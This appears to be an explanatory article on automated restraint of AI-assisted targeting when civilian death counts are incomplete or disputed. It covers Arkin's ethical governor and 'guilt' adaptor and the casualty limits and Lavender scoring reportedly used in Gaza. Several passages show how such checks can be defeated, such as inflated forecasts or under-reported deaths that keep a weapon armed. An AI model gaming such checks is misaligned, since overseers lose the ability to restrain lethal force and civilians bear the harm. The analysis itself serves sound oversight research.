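# Automated oversight in wartime when civilian harm is uncertain and disputed

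## What automated oversight needs to know about civilian harm

Automated oversight in wartime uses software, with little or no human work at each step, to monitor or limit the use of force or of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that helps direct it. This oversight depends on facts about who has died, which are hard to get in war. Suppose a government requires a targeting system to pause once it has contributed to ten civilian deaths. A strike then hits an apartment block. The military responsible reports 0 civilian deaths, a group that records casualties by name reports 8, and the local health ministry reports 40. The oversight software would pause the system if it relied on the ministry's count, but not if it relied on either of the others.

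The three figures can differ without anyone lying. The military may have classed everyone in the building as a fighter. The recording group may publish only the deaths it has confirmed, and the ministry may count all the dead without separating civilians from fighters. The average of the three figures, 16, does not measure anything that any of them counted.

Militaries already use AI to help make targeting decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, describes systems that propose targets, recommend courses of action and help assess expected civilian harm. In the US-led air campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions.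 Speed is much of the appeal of these systems, and a large part of the case for oversight that runs as fast as targeting, but faster software doesn't make it quicker to find out who died.

### Monitoring, restraint and the moment of the check

Some oversight only monitors, by logging strikes, collecting reports of deaths or alerting an officer. A *restraint mechanism* blocks, pauses or narrows an action when some condition holds. That condition, often a number, is its *trigger*. The same bad data do more damage in a restraint mechanism than in a monitor, because a trigger has to turn conflicting figures into a yes or a no. A monitor can show civilian harm figures of 0, 8 and 40 side by side with the origin of each, which is useful to a person who knows the sources.

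A check made before a strike can only use a forecast of civilian harm, which militaries call a *collateral damage estimate*. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), a legal study for the London institute Chatham House, lists what a sound forecast draws on: where civilians are by day and by night, the weapon's size, guidance and fuse, how the target and surrounding buildings are constructed, and what happens to hospitals or water treatment if the power fails. Some militaries also set a *casualty cut-off value*, the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs a higher commander's approval or may not go ahead.

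After a strike, an automated check can use reported outcomes. The military examines what it hit and with what effect in its own *battle damage assessment*. Monitoring groups and UN offices do *incident recording*, building a count event by event from reports, images, names and witnesses.

Both kinds of check need *ground truth*, the facts used to test a system's output or a rule's condition. Before a strike, some of these facts are available in principle, such as whether a building is still a barracks or has become a school. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raised that question. But the people relying on the system may have no way to look. Human Rights Watch worries that a commander using AI for targeting will apply the law to a picture of the situation that nobody at the screen can test, and that may be wrong in ways the interface does not show. After a strike, the deaths are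 a fact, but they may be hard to verify because the site is under fire, under enemy control or closed to outsiders.

The two kinds of check affect each other. Gillard recommends that militaries review the harm each attack caused as soon as possible, so that later forecasts improve. But if the reviews miss deaths, later forecasts will also be too low, and comparing the two will show agreement even though both are too low. One bad outcome doesn't refute a forecast either. An estimate of two expected deaths may have been reasonable even though nine people died. Distinguishing bad luck from a faulty method requires honest counts from many strikes.

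### Four facts inside one number

"Ten civilian deaths caused by this system" contains four claims: that people died, how many died, that they were civilians, and who or what caused their deaths. *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), a handbook from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), requires recorders to document at minimum all four for each incident, along with its place, date and type. According to the handbook, recorders often cannot fill in every entry. After a suicide bombing in a city, they may know the number of dead and the cause but not the names. They may know the names but not whether a victim was shopping or fighting. Where several armed groups operate in one area, they may know everything about the victims except who killed them.

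The fact that people died is usually the easiest of the four to establish, but reports of it can still be wrong. Five news outlets may carry the same report from one agency, a problem OHCHR calls circular reporting. OHCHR's recorders therefore aim to confirm each piece of information with two additional independent and reliable sources, or with one if the first source is a reliable witness or other first-hand source. They then apply the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well short of the proof a criminal court would want. This process is slower than software that reads news feeds.

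A reported death toll depends partly on which deaths the counter decides to include. In armed conflicts OHCHR has generally recorded only direct deaths from weapons, leaving out people who died because the fighting cut off food or medical care. Rules about evidence matter as much. For Syria, the office at one time included only killings for which it had the date, the place, and the victim's first name, family name and father's name, which helped distinguish people who shared the other two names. Such a rule prevents duplicates but also excludes every body that nobody could identify. OHCHR warns that this can bias the figures, for example where most of the unidentified dead are women and children. The office eventually stopped trying to produce casualty figures for Syria because reliable information was so difficult to get.

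Civilian status is harder, because it is partly a legal question. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, and civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Gillard notes that the test differs between wars among states and wars with armed groups. *Dealing with ambiguity when publishing or releasing information*, by the standards organisation Every Casualty, describes four ways that casualty recorders handle doubtful cases. They can record the best-supported status and flag the doubt, hold the case back, put it in an "unknown" category, or publish the total and break down only the known statuses. When sources conflict, some recorders publish a minimum and a maximum, and others follow the majority, according to Every Casualty's *Rules that casualty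 recorders apply to assigning status*.

A trigger based on civilian deaths needs a rule for counting people whose status is unknown. Suppose an incident leaves 14 dead, of whom 6 were clearly civilians, 3 were clearly fighters and 5 are of unknown status. The civilian count is 6 if the software includes only confirmed civilians and 11 if it also includes the unknowns, so the rule decides whether a threshold of ten is crossed. The law on attacks favours the higher figure, since the treaty requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The US Department of Defense moved in that direction in July 2023, when it added to its Law of War Manual a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the lawyers Kobi Leins and Helen Durham ask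 where that information comes from, now that private companies supply so much of the satellite imagery and data, and who would notice if someone had tampered with it. But the presumption was meant to guide decisions to attack, not to count the dead afterwards, so whoever writes the trigger still has to choose how to count the unknowns.

The last fact, who caused the deaths, is often recorded only as a broad group. OHCHR sometimes attributes deaths only to "pro-government elements" or "anti-government elements" because it cannot name a unit. Oversight of an AI system requires more detail, because the hypothetical rule applies to a system that *contributed* to deaths. Someone must know which strikes used the system and what it added to each decision. OHCHR's minimum list has no entry for software used in targeting. Only the military, and perhaps its contractor, has that information, and it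 is often classified. An outside recorder could therefore document all ten deaths fully and still be unable to say whether the rule applied.

### Incomplete and late counts

A trigger can fail by firing when it should not (a *false alarm*) or by not firing when it should (a *miss*). How often each happens depends on two properties of the trigger's source. The *reporting fraction* is the share of real deaths that the source records. The *reporting delay* is the time between a death and its appearance in the source in a form that software or an official can use.

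Suppose that strikes guided by one system kill 20 civilians in a month, and that a recording group will eventually document 12 of them, a reporting fraction of 60 percent. The group has confirmed 6 deaths by the end of the month and takes three more months to confirm the other 6. A trigger set at 10 confirmed deaths does not fire at the end of the month, which is a miss because the real toll is twice the threshold. It fires when the late confirmations arrive, after the system has been in use for up to three months longer than the rule intended.

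Lowering the threshold to five would have caught this case on time, but it could also cause false alarms. Suppose that in the following month the system kills 3 civilians, but the early count is 7 because two outlets listed the same family under different spellings and one of the dead was a fighter. Three civilian deaths would then trigger a rule meant for ten. Scaling up the early count is also unsafe, because in the middle of a war it is rarely clear what share of the deaths a source has recorded. Six confirmed deaths imply 10 actual deaths if the source has recorded 60 percent so far, and 30 if it has recorded 20 percent.

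Many careful sources publish a *verified minimum*, a count of confirmed deaths only, which the true number almost certainly exceeds. If a threshold is set at ten deaths, a verified minimum of 12 is strong evidence that it was reached, but a verified minimum of 6 is hardly any evidence that it wasn't. A trigger that treats the lower count as such evidence will predictably miss cases in which ten or more people died. Statisticians can try to estimate the uncounted deaths with surveys or with *capture-recapture*, which uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many deaths are on none of them. OHCHR keeps such estimates apart from casualty recording because they do not rest on individually documented deaths.

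Counts also change after publication. In January 2019, the UN mission in Libya warned that its figures were probably incomplete and might change as new information emerged. A trigger needs a rule for such revisions too. If a pause begins at eleven deaths and a later review reduces the count to nine, the rule must determine whether the system restarts. Both sides in a war will have noticed that revisions can switch the system on and off.

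### What the law of armed conflict requires

Four rules in the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, are relevant to these mechanisms. *Distinction* forbids attacks directed at civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a military target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Precautions* require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. The fourth rule requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would violate distinction or proportionality.

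Israel and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I, which sets out these rules. They are bound instead by customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the duty to cancel as both a treaty rule and a customary one, and Gillard reports general agreement that proportionality is customary too. But a speaker from the Israeli military, in a personal capacity, told a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL (2021), that states disagree about the scope and phrasing of the customary duty to take precautions.

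Lawyers judge proportionality by weighing the civilian harm an attacker could reasonably foresee when deciding on an attack against the military gain the attacker anticipated. A death toll records only the harm that occurred, and the anticipated military gain is often secret. So a strike that killed 15 civilians may have been lawful, if the expected harm was small or the target very important, and a strike that killed nobody may have been unlawful. Human Rights Watch says that using an AI system whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate breaks the rules whether or not anyone is harmed. According to the ICRC, even a proportionate attack on a military target is lawful only if the attacker has also taken all feasible precautions. OHCHR therefore tells its recorders that listing someone as a casualty does not necessarily mean there was a violation.

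The ten-death rule would add up deaths over many strikes, which takes the count further from the legal test. Proportionality applies to each attack as a whole, though one attack can include several linked strikes. A war crimes tribunal once suggested that a run of doubtful attacks might become unlawful through their cumulative harm, but Gillard finds little, if any, support for the idea. She does think repeated high harm raises the question of whether the attacker was taking proper precautions at all. This is probably the best legal argument for a cumulative trigger. On this argument, a high total is a reason to stop and examine how the system chooses and checks its targets, but it doesn't settle whether any one strike was a crime.

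The duty to cancel or suspend an attack has limits as a basis for automated restraint. It applies only while someone can still stop the attack, so a trigger that runs on reported deaths comes too late for the strike that caused them and can affect only later ones. The duty also depends on a breach being "apparent", which Gillard reads as a high threshold. A pilot who sees unexpected civilians may not know how much the target matters to the wider operation. If the breach is not apparent, the pilot's duty is to pass the information to those who coordinate the attack. Software that watches a drone feed is usually in the same position, because it may detect people in a courtyard without having any measure of what the strike is for.

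Governments can set limits stricter than the law, and they have done so. NATO ran its air campaign in Libya under a "zero civilian casualty allowance", and from August 2010 the international force in Afghanistan required commanders to determine that no civilians were present before approving a strike. Gillard treats such limits as policy and adds that policy cannot loosen the law, so approval from a more senior commander does not make a disproportionate attack lawful. A pause after ten civilian deaths would also be a policy limit. The government that set it would not have to show that any of the deaths was unlawful, but would have to say in advance whose count it would use and how it would count the dead whose status is unknown.

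## Arkin's ethical governor and ethical adaptor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led one of the first detailed attempts to build limits on killing into a weapon's software. His group finished the design in 2009. It included an *ethical governor*, which checks each attack before an armed robot fires, and an *ethical adaptor*, which switches off weapons if an attack does more harm than forecast. The group published its rules, formulas and test values, so readers can calculate how an incomplete count of the dead would affect the system.

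The US Army Research Office funded the three-year project. In the final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin described the software as an artificial "conscience" and hoped for robots that could "perhaps act more humanely than humans do" under great stress. The group built and tested its prototypes in a simulator.

### How the governor permits or blocks an attack

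The governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. When the control software proposes to fire, the governor allows the shot, replaces it with a permitted action or cancels it. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner define the set of possible responses that are lethal and break the rules, and state the aim as keeping every response in that set from reaching the weapons.

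The rules take the form of *constraints*. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, a military's orders about when its forces may fire. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a plain description for the operator and a logical formula for the software. The ban on attacking cultural property, for example, has the formula "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". If both statements are true, the robot may not fire.

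Another part of the software turns sensor data, maps and intelligence into true-or-false statements like these, and refreshes them on every cycle. The governor then runs through five questions, and a "no" to any of them stops the attack:

1. Has a human authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and does a military need exist?
2. Is the target's identity certain enough? (If it isn't, the robot can move or look again to improve the estimate.)
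3. Is the attack clear of every active prohibition?
4. Does at least one obligation require the attack?
5. Can some weapon, fired from some position, keep the expected civilian harm within the limit for this target?

The fourth question makes the governor stricter than the law, which only requires an attack to be permissible. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan defend this stricter standard in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* as a way to keep humans answerable. Before each mission, the operator must read and individually accept every obligation that could lead the robot to kill.

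For the fifth question, the software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It goes through the release positions that would work, discards any that break a prohibition, and estimates the expected harm from each of the rest. It picks the position with the least expected harm and accepts it if that harm is within the limit for a target of that importance. Otherwise it tries a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, the robot holds fire.

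In the prototype, m ran from 1 to 5. A target of importance 1 justified no collateral damage, 2 justified a low level, 3 and 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. The table works much like a casualty cut-off value, but with broad levels instead of a number of deaths. The weapon figures were invented too. A 500-pound bomb was 90 percent effective against a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire missile was 20 percent effective and could hurt civilians up to 20 feet away. The search stops at the first weapon that meets the limit, so it does not always find the least harmful attack and can select the bomb without checking a missile that might have harmed no civilians.

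The group demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The control software proposed to fire, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and it gave the human commander that reason. In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected bomb positions that would have damaged either building and chose one that spared both. That position might have killed the people in the taxi, but the governor allowed the risk because of the target's importance.

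These tests are good evidence that the logic works when the facts are right, but the simulator supplied those facts, including the hospital's location. If the map had shown a warehouse there, the same logic could have approved a bomb that destroyed the hospital. Arkin and his co-authors acknowledged that they were assuming targets would be identified accurately, which technology could not yet do in most situations.

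### The adaptor's "guilt" value

The adaptor was meant for attacks that the governor approved but that turned out badly. It keeps a running number called guilt. Arkin and colleagues stress that the word refers only to this number and that the robot feels nothing.

After each attack the robot's software estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It looks at civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. For each kind of harm it applies the test

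observed harm − forecast harm > tolerance

and adds to the guilt value if the test is met. With a tolerance of zero, a single casualty above the forecast is enough. The amount added is

guilt = a × (β − θ)

where β is a weighted sum of the harm plus an adjustment from the operator, θ is a threshold set for each robot before the mission, and a is a scaling factor for the mission's importance. The factor is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

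The total can only rise during a mission. As it passes set levels, the adaptor disables one class of weapons after another, the most destructive first. When the total reaches its maximum, the adaptor disables them all, and the robot can then only do jobs such as reconnaissance until humans have reviewed what happened. An operator can override the ban by explicitly taking responsibility and submitting to an outside review.

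To demonstrate this, the group simulated an unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, on a mission of medium importance with a maximum guilt of 100. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit after forecasting no civilian harm. Ground troops nearby then found two dead civilians, and the helicopter's sensors detected a badly damaged building. The group chose the weights below arbitrarily, as placeholders.

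| Harm | Weight | Amount in the scenario | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties above the accepted level | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Building damage above the accepted level | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The sum is 77, and 0.75 × 77 gives a guilt value of 57.75, which was enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacked its next target with a Hellfire missile and again caused more civilian casualties than forecast. This raised the guilt value to its maximum and disabled all its weapons.

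The table records two deaths as an excess of 1 because the demonstration measured excess in levels of damage rather than in people. Counting people would have given 0.75 × (2 + 100 + 25) = 95.25, almost enough to disarm the helicopter after one attack.

### What happens when sensors miss some of the dead

Suppose the software forecasts 2 civilian deaths, an attack kills 6 civilians, and the robot's sensors detect 3 of those deaths. The adaptor registers an excess of 3 − 2 = 1, but the true excess is 6 − 2 = 4. The sensors detect half of the deaths, but the adaptor registers only a quarter of the excess because it subtracts the full forecast from a partial count.

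If the excess is counted in people and no buildings are damaged, the attack adds 0.75 × (3 + 50) = 39.75 to the guilt value under the weights above. A full count would have added 0.75 × (6 + 200) = 154.5, enough to disarm the robot at once. If later attacks have the same death toll and the same count, the value passes 100 only after the third attack, when 18 civilians have died.

A slightly worse view of the scene would stop the adaptor from working. If the sensors detect only 2 of the 6 dead, the observed harm equals the forecast and the guilt value stays at zero, however many times this happens. The guilt value also stays at zero if they detect 3 and the tolerance is 1. Scaling up the sensors' count to account for missed deaths is no safer than scaling up an early casualty record, because the count is likely to be least complete after the most destructive attacks. An overhead camera can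 show bodies in a street but miss those under a collapsed roof.

Even with perfect sensors, the adaptor responds more to how far harm exceeds the forecast than to the harm itself. An attack that was expected to kill six civilians and does kill six adds nothing to the robot's guilt value. A unit that wanted to keep its robot armed could therefore raise its forecasts, up to the limit the governor allows for the target.

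### Late reports and reports from the unit being judged

Troops near the target reported the two deaths to the simulated helicopter before its next attack. Without their report, the adaptor would have counted only the building, and the guilt value would have been 0.75 × 25 = 18.75.

If the helicopter attacks again one hour after the bombing and the troops reach the site an hour after that, the deaths are counted too late to affect the weapon used in the second attack. If rescuers find the bodies a week later, the mission is already over. An after-action process would draw lessons from such cases and could add prohibitions for later missions, but the group had only designed this process, not built it.

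Because the value never falls during a mission, a mistaken report of civilian deaths also stays in the total unless an operator steps in. Arkin and his co-authors accept this because they wanted the robot to become less destructive whenever outcomes were uncertain. A false alarm can therefore leave the robot with fewer weapons for the rest of a mission, which may matter little on a patrol but be serious for troops who depend on its support.

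The bigger weakness is that, apart from the robot's own sensors, the adaptor relies on reports from operators, friendly troops and military intelligence. Some of those people may have asked for the attack, and they may need the robot's bombs again that afternoon. If they had recorded the two dead civilians as fighters, the guilt value would again have been 18.75. That could happen without anyone lying, as it can in the US military's own assessments of civilian harm. The operator's side also grades the mission's importance, and a grade of highly important would have cut the guilt value from 57.75 to 38.5, though the forecast would have been just as wrong.

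### The case for armed robots and Sharkey's objections

Arkin argues for such machines by comparing them with soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot at an unclear figure to stay alive, but an army can accept losing a robot, so the robot can hold fire until the target is clear. In a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Arkin adds that robots don't get angry, may eventually have better sensors than people, and can combine more information before firing. He also mentions the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One suspected cause was the crew's tendency to fit new information to what they already believed.

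The strongest part of this case is holding fire when identification is uncertain, because that doesn't require a count of the dead. But it only helps if the software assigns low confidence when it should. If the software misidentifies a target with high confidence, the target passes the governor's second check as easily as a correctly identified one.

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who wants a ban on autonomous lethal targeting, thinks that such mistakes are unavoidable. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" because it depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. He writes that sensors might detect a human but could give little indication of whether that human was a civilian, and that the law gives programmers no usable definition of one. Image recognition has since improved enormously,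 which dates his remarks about cameras, but his argument about context has held up better. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey mentions children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead as cases where a person would see a reason not to shoot. The governor did prevent an attack on the soldiers at the funeral, but only because they were in a mapped cemetery, and the same location test would not have protected them at a graveside elsewhere.

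Arkin replies that machines need to do better than soldiers but need not be perfect. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (Arkin, 2014) leaves open whether they can follow the law as well as humans do, and Arkin has favoured a moratorium over a ban while that remains unsettled. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls parts of his architecture dated but endorses the standard of beating the average soldier. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that this standard assumes a contested moral theory in which essentially only results count. Respondents to Arkin's own survey for the Army project were also more demanding, with 66 percent wanting higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers.

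On proportionality, Sharkey separates the easy problem of choosing and aiming a weapon so that fewer civilians die from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem. In his example, better software might mean that an attack near a school kills 50 children where another bomb would have killed all 200. The governor solves a version of the easy problem, but for the hard one it looks up an answer in a table that people filled in beforehand. Arkin and his co-authors point out that it would consider more options than a typical soldier and seek the one with the least harm. That is a fair reply on the easy problem, but it doesn't explain where the values in the table should come from.

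Sharkey also argues that a target's value should be discounted by the chance that the target isn't there. He cites a strike in Afghanistan in which CIA drone operators mistook a man for Osama bin Laden and killed three people, later reported to be locals gathering scrap metal. The example also supports Arkin, because humans made the mistake.

Sharkey compares the adaptor to a thermostat and suggests calling it a "weapons disabler". In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, he and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman warn that words like "guilt" could lead politicians to believe that the robot reasons about right and wrong. They also say that the adaptor relies on humans to report violations. That is slightly too strong, since the design lets the robot's sensors add to the total, but in the demonstration soldiers found the dead. Arkin's group claims only that a robot that can lay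 down its arms after unexpected harm is better than one that can't. This is true as long as nobody takes a low guilt value as proof that few civilians died.

### Later uses of the design

In 2017 Arkin still thought ethical software of this kind was probably "a decade or two away" from the battlefield. By then his group had adapted the governor for health care. A small humanoid robot followed rules from occupational therapy manuals and stepped in when relations between people with early Parkinson's disease and their carers went wrong.

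Arkin has since returned to weapons with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He wrote *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* with Wagner and other colleagues, including two engineers from the arms company Lockheed Martin. The paper proposes scoring a weapon before anyone deploys it. In its example, a simulator would generate many variants of the old scenario of the convoy, the hospital and the taxi, and record how the weapon behaves in each. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it just meets the legal minimum, and higher scores show how far it exceeds that minimum.

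A simulator can record every simulated death, so these tests avoid the adaptor's problem of missing deaths that nobody sees. But a simulation score doesn't measure how many people the weapon later kills in a war. Checking that would require the same slow and disputed death counts that the adaptor needed.

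## Numerical limits on expected civilian deaths in Gaza

Arkin's governor looked up the acceptable level of harm in a table of invented values, but Israeli officers in Gaza used real ones. After Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023, the Israeli military set limits on how many civilians officers could put at risk in each strike, and officers reportedly used software to estimate whether a planned strike stayed within them. These casualty cut-off values were triggers that depended on a forecast, so a limit of 20 restrained a strike only if the forecast was roughly right.

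Most of the public evidence comes from Israeli soldiers and officers who spoke anonymously. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, published by the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. Patrick Kingsley (2024) and his New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute important parts of these accounts.

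### How planners forecast the deaths from a strike

A collateral damage estimate starts with the target. A tunnel takes a heavier bomb than a man in a car, and a man at home at night will usually have his family around him. Planners then work out which buildings the weapon would destroy or damage, how many people are likely to be inside at that hour, and what share of them would die. In simplified form, the sum for each building is

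expected deaths = usual occupants × share present × chance of death

Suppose a bomb would flatten a house where 10 people normally live and damage a block next door where 20 live. Planners think half the residents have fled. They give anyone still in the house a 100 percent chance of dying and anyone still in the block a 20 percent chance. The estimate is 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 5 deaths in the house and 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 in the block, or 7 in all.

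Militaries can test what a bomb does to a building, but they have to estimate how many people will be inside on a given night. US planners have used a reference table of population densities to do this, which is reasonable for a city at peace but much less reasonable when residents are fleeing.

The estimate also tends to leave out what happens after the blast. In October 2024 several displaced people burned to death after an Israeli strike on a hospital compound in central Gaza. Israeli officials told reporters that the missile had probably hit munitions that Hamas stored there. If so, the fire depended on munitions the planners may not have known about.

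The most serious omission from the estimate is the chance that the target is the wrong person. The estimate covers only the people around the target, on the assumption that the target is a fighter.

### The reported limits

For comparison, +972 Magazine quotes Peter Gersten, an American general who helped command the war against the Islamic State group, on US limits. The limit was typically zero expected civilian deaths for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden. Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike that put 15 civilians at risk. The Pentagon had dropped these limits from its doctrine by 2018.

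Israeli protocols have four risk levels, which allow no civilian deaths, up to 5, up to 10 or up to 20. Kingsley and colleagues report that the standard level changed several times.

| Date | Civilians that officers could endanger without special permission |
|---|---|
| Before the war | Usually 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more |
| October 7, 2023 | 20 per strike |
| October 8 | 20 per strike, and 500 a day across all strikes |
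| October 10 | 20 per strike, with no daily limit |
| November 5 | 10 per strike on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | 10 per strike on nearly all targets except the most senior Hamas commanders |

The daily limit was a cumulative trigger, like the hypothetical ten-death rule, but it counted forecast deaths, so it could take effect before any deaths were confirmed. Twenty-five strikes at the per-strike maximum would have reached it. Military officials called it a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill. The high command dropped the limit after two days, which was easy to do because it had set the limit itself.

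Abraham's sources give similar figures for individual strikes. One said officers could kill up to 20 civilians for each junior militant, and another said 15. One officer, identified as B., recalled that the limit fell from 15 to 5 after the first week and later rose again. Several sources described approvals to kill more than 100 civilians in strikes on senior commanders, including about 300 in the attack on the Hamas brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

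The two investigations agree closely, so the numbers are probably about right. The IDF also told the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7, but that its methods stayed within the law. The sharper disagreement is over how officers used the numbers. Abraham's sources say that one limit covered every suspected junior militant, and that nobody weighed the value of killing a particular man against the expected civilian harm. The IDF told the Guardian that its procedures require assessing both for each target, and that it does not make these assessments by category.

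### How Lavender reportedly chose people

According to Abraham, the names of junior militants came largely from a program called Lavender. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. War makes civilians change phones and addresses, but The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that doing so often could raise a person's score, as could being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

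Other programs included the Gospel, which proposed buildings and other sites as targets, and "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when a marked person entered their family home.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender by hand and found 90 percent correct. According to Abraham's sources, the army then let officers treat the list almost as an order. The list had about 37,000 names at its longest. B. described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target to make sure that the voice on the phone was a man's, a check that could not detect male civilians on the list.

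Reporters at other outlets found more variation in how targets were checked. The Post's sources said the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, cut this to one when the war began, and sometimes used none. Vetting a target could take three minutes or five hours. Some officers who spoke to Kingsley and colleagues confirmed that someone was a militant only after hearing the person talk about belonging to Hamas's military wing. Three others said that in their units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

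The IDF goes further in its statement to the Guardian, denying that it uses any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It calls the program "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says that analysts must examine each target independently. The Times's sources also describe Lavender as a database, of phone numbers and home addresses. But three people told the Post about the scores, and Abraham obtained a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and choosing a threshold. The evidence for some kind of scoring is strong. It is less clear how often officers attacked on the score alone, and this probably differed between units.

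### Counting residents by their phones

Once officers had a target, they needed to know how many civilians were nearby. In the most careful cases, they hacked the target's phone to listen to the room, or spent more than an hour tracing the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building. Early in the war, they didn't have time to do this for many low-ranking targets.

Kingsley and colleagues report that officers instead routinely used a simple model to estimate how many people remained in a building. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained, then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If half the residents of a sector seemed to have left, a house there with 10 pre-war residents was counted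 as having 5.

A soldier described to The Washington Post a variant that showed the result as a traffic light. A building with an estimated occupancy of 25 percent or less showed green, and analysts could pass it to a commander for a decision. The percentage is a poor guide to whether a strike would exceed a limit on deaths, because 25 percent is 2 people in a house with 8 residents and 50 people in a tower with 200.

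The errors in this method mostly push the estimate down. A phone with a flat battery is counted as a resident who has left, and a network failure can make a whole district look empty. Bombing causes both problems. Displaced families also crowd into the houses still standing, but the formula, as the sources described it, only subtracts from the prewar number of residents, so it leaves these families out.

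On November 16, 2023, Israel struck a street on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was aiming at a Hamas tunnel. The strike hit a house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside and that at least 42 of them died. Most of the neighbourhood's residents had left, so the estimate from the formula would have been only a few people in the house. Even without an adjustment for people leaving, the estimate would have been 16, still below the original limit of 20. Phone service had also failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so a search for the residents' phones might have found no one.

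The pre-war figures may have been wrong too. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the phone method, Human Rights Watch found military data online with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. More than a quarter of Gaza's people had been born since that census.

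Estimates could also be out of date by the time of a strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer with links to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. An official familiar with the attack told the Times that the target had already left and that the strike killed two women.

The IDF did not answer the Times's questions about the model. It told the Guardian in a statement that it uses various methods and intelligence to make each estimate as accurate as circumstances allow.

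### How a strike within its limit can kill only civilians

If one in ten of the 37,000 names was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. If the sample had 300 names, chance alone would give the 90 percent result a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the number of wrong names could be from about 2,400 to 5,000. The list also grew when officers lowered the threshold, and the added names were probably less reliable than those in the sample.

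Because civilians far outnumber militants in Gaza, a program that wrongly lists only a small share of civilians can still produce a list that is one-tenth civilians. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 wrong names would mean an error for about one civilian in 600.

Suppose that officers order 100 strikes on people from the list, and that 10 of the targets are civilians listed by mistake. Each target's house has 5 other people in it, all civilians. The forecast of 5 is right, and the limit is 15. Suppose also, for illustration, that one target in five has left home by the time the bomb falls. Then 90 × 0.8 = 72 strikes kill a militant, and the other 28 kill only civilians. Those 28 strikes kill 140 family members and 8 of the wrongly listed men, 148 people in total, even though all 100 strikes were within the limit.

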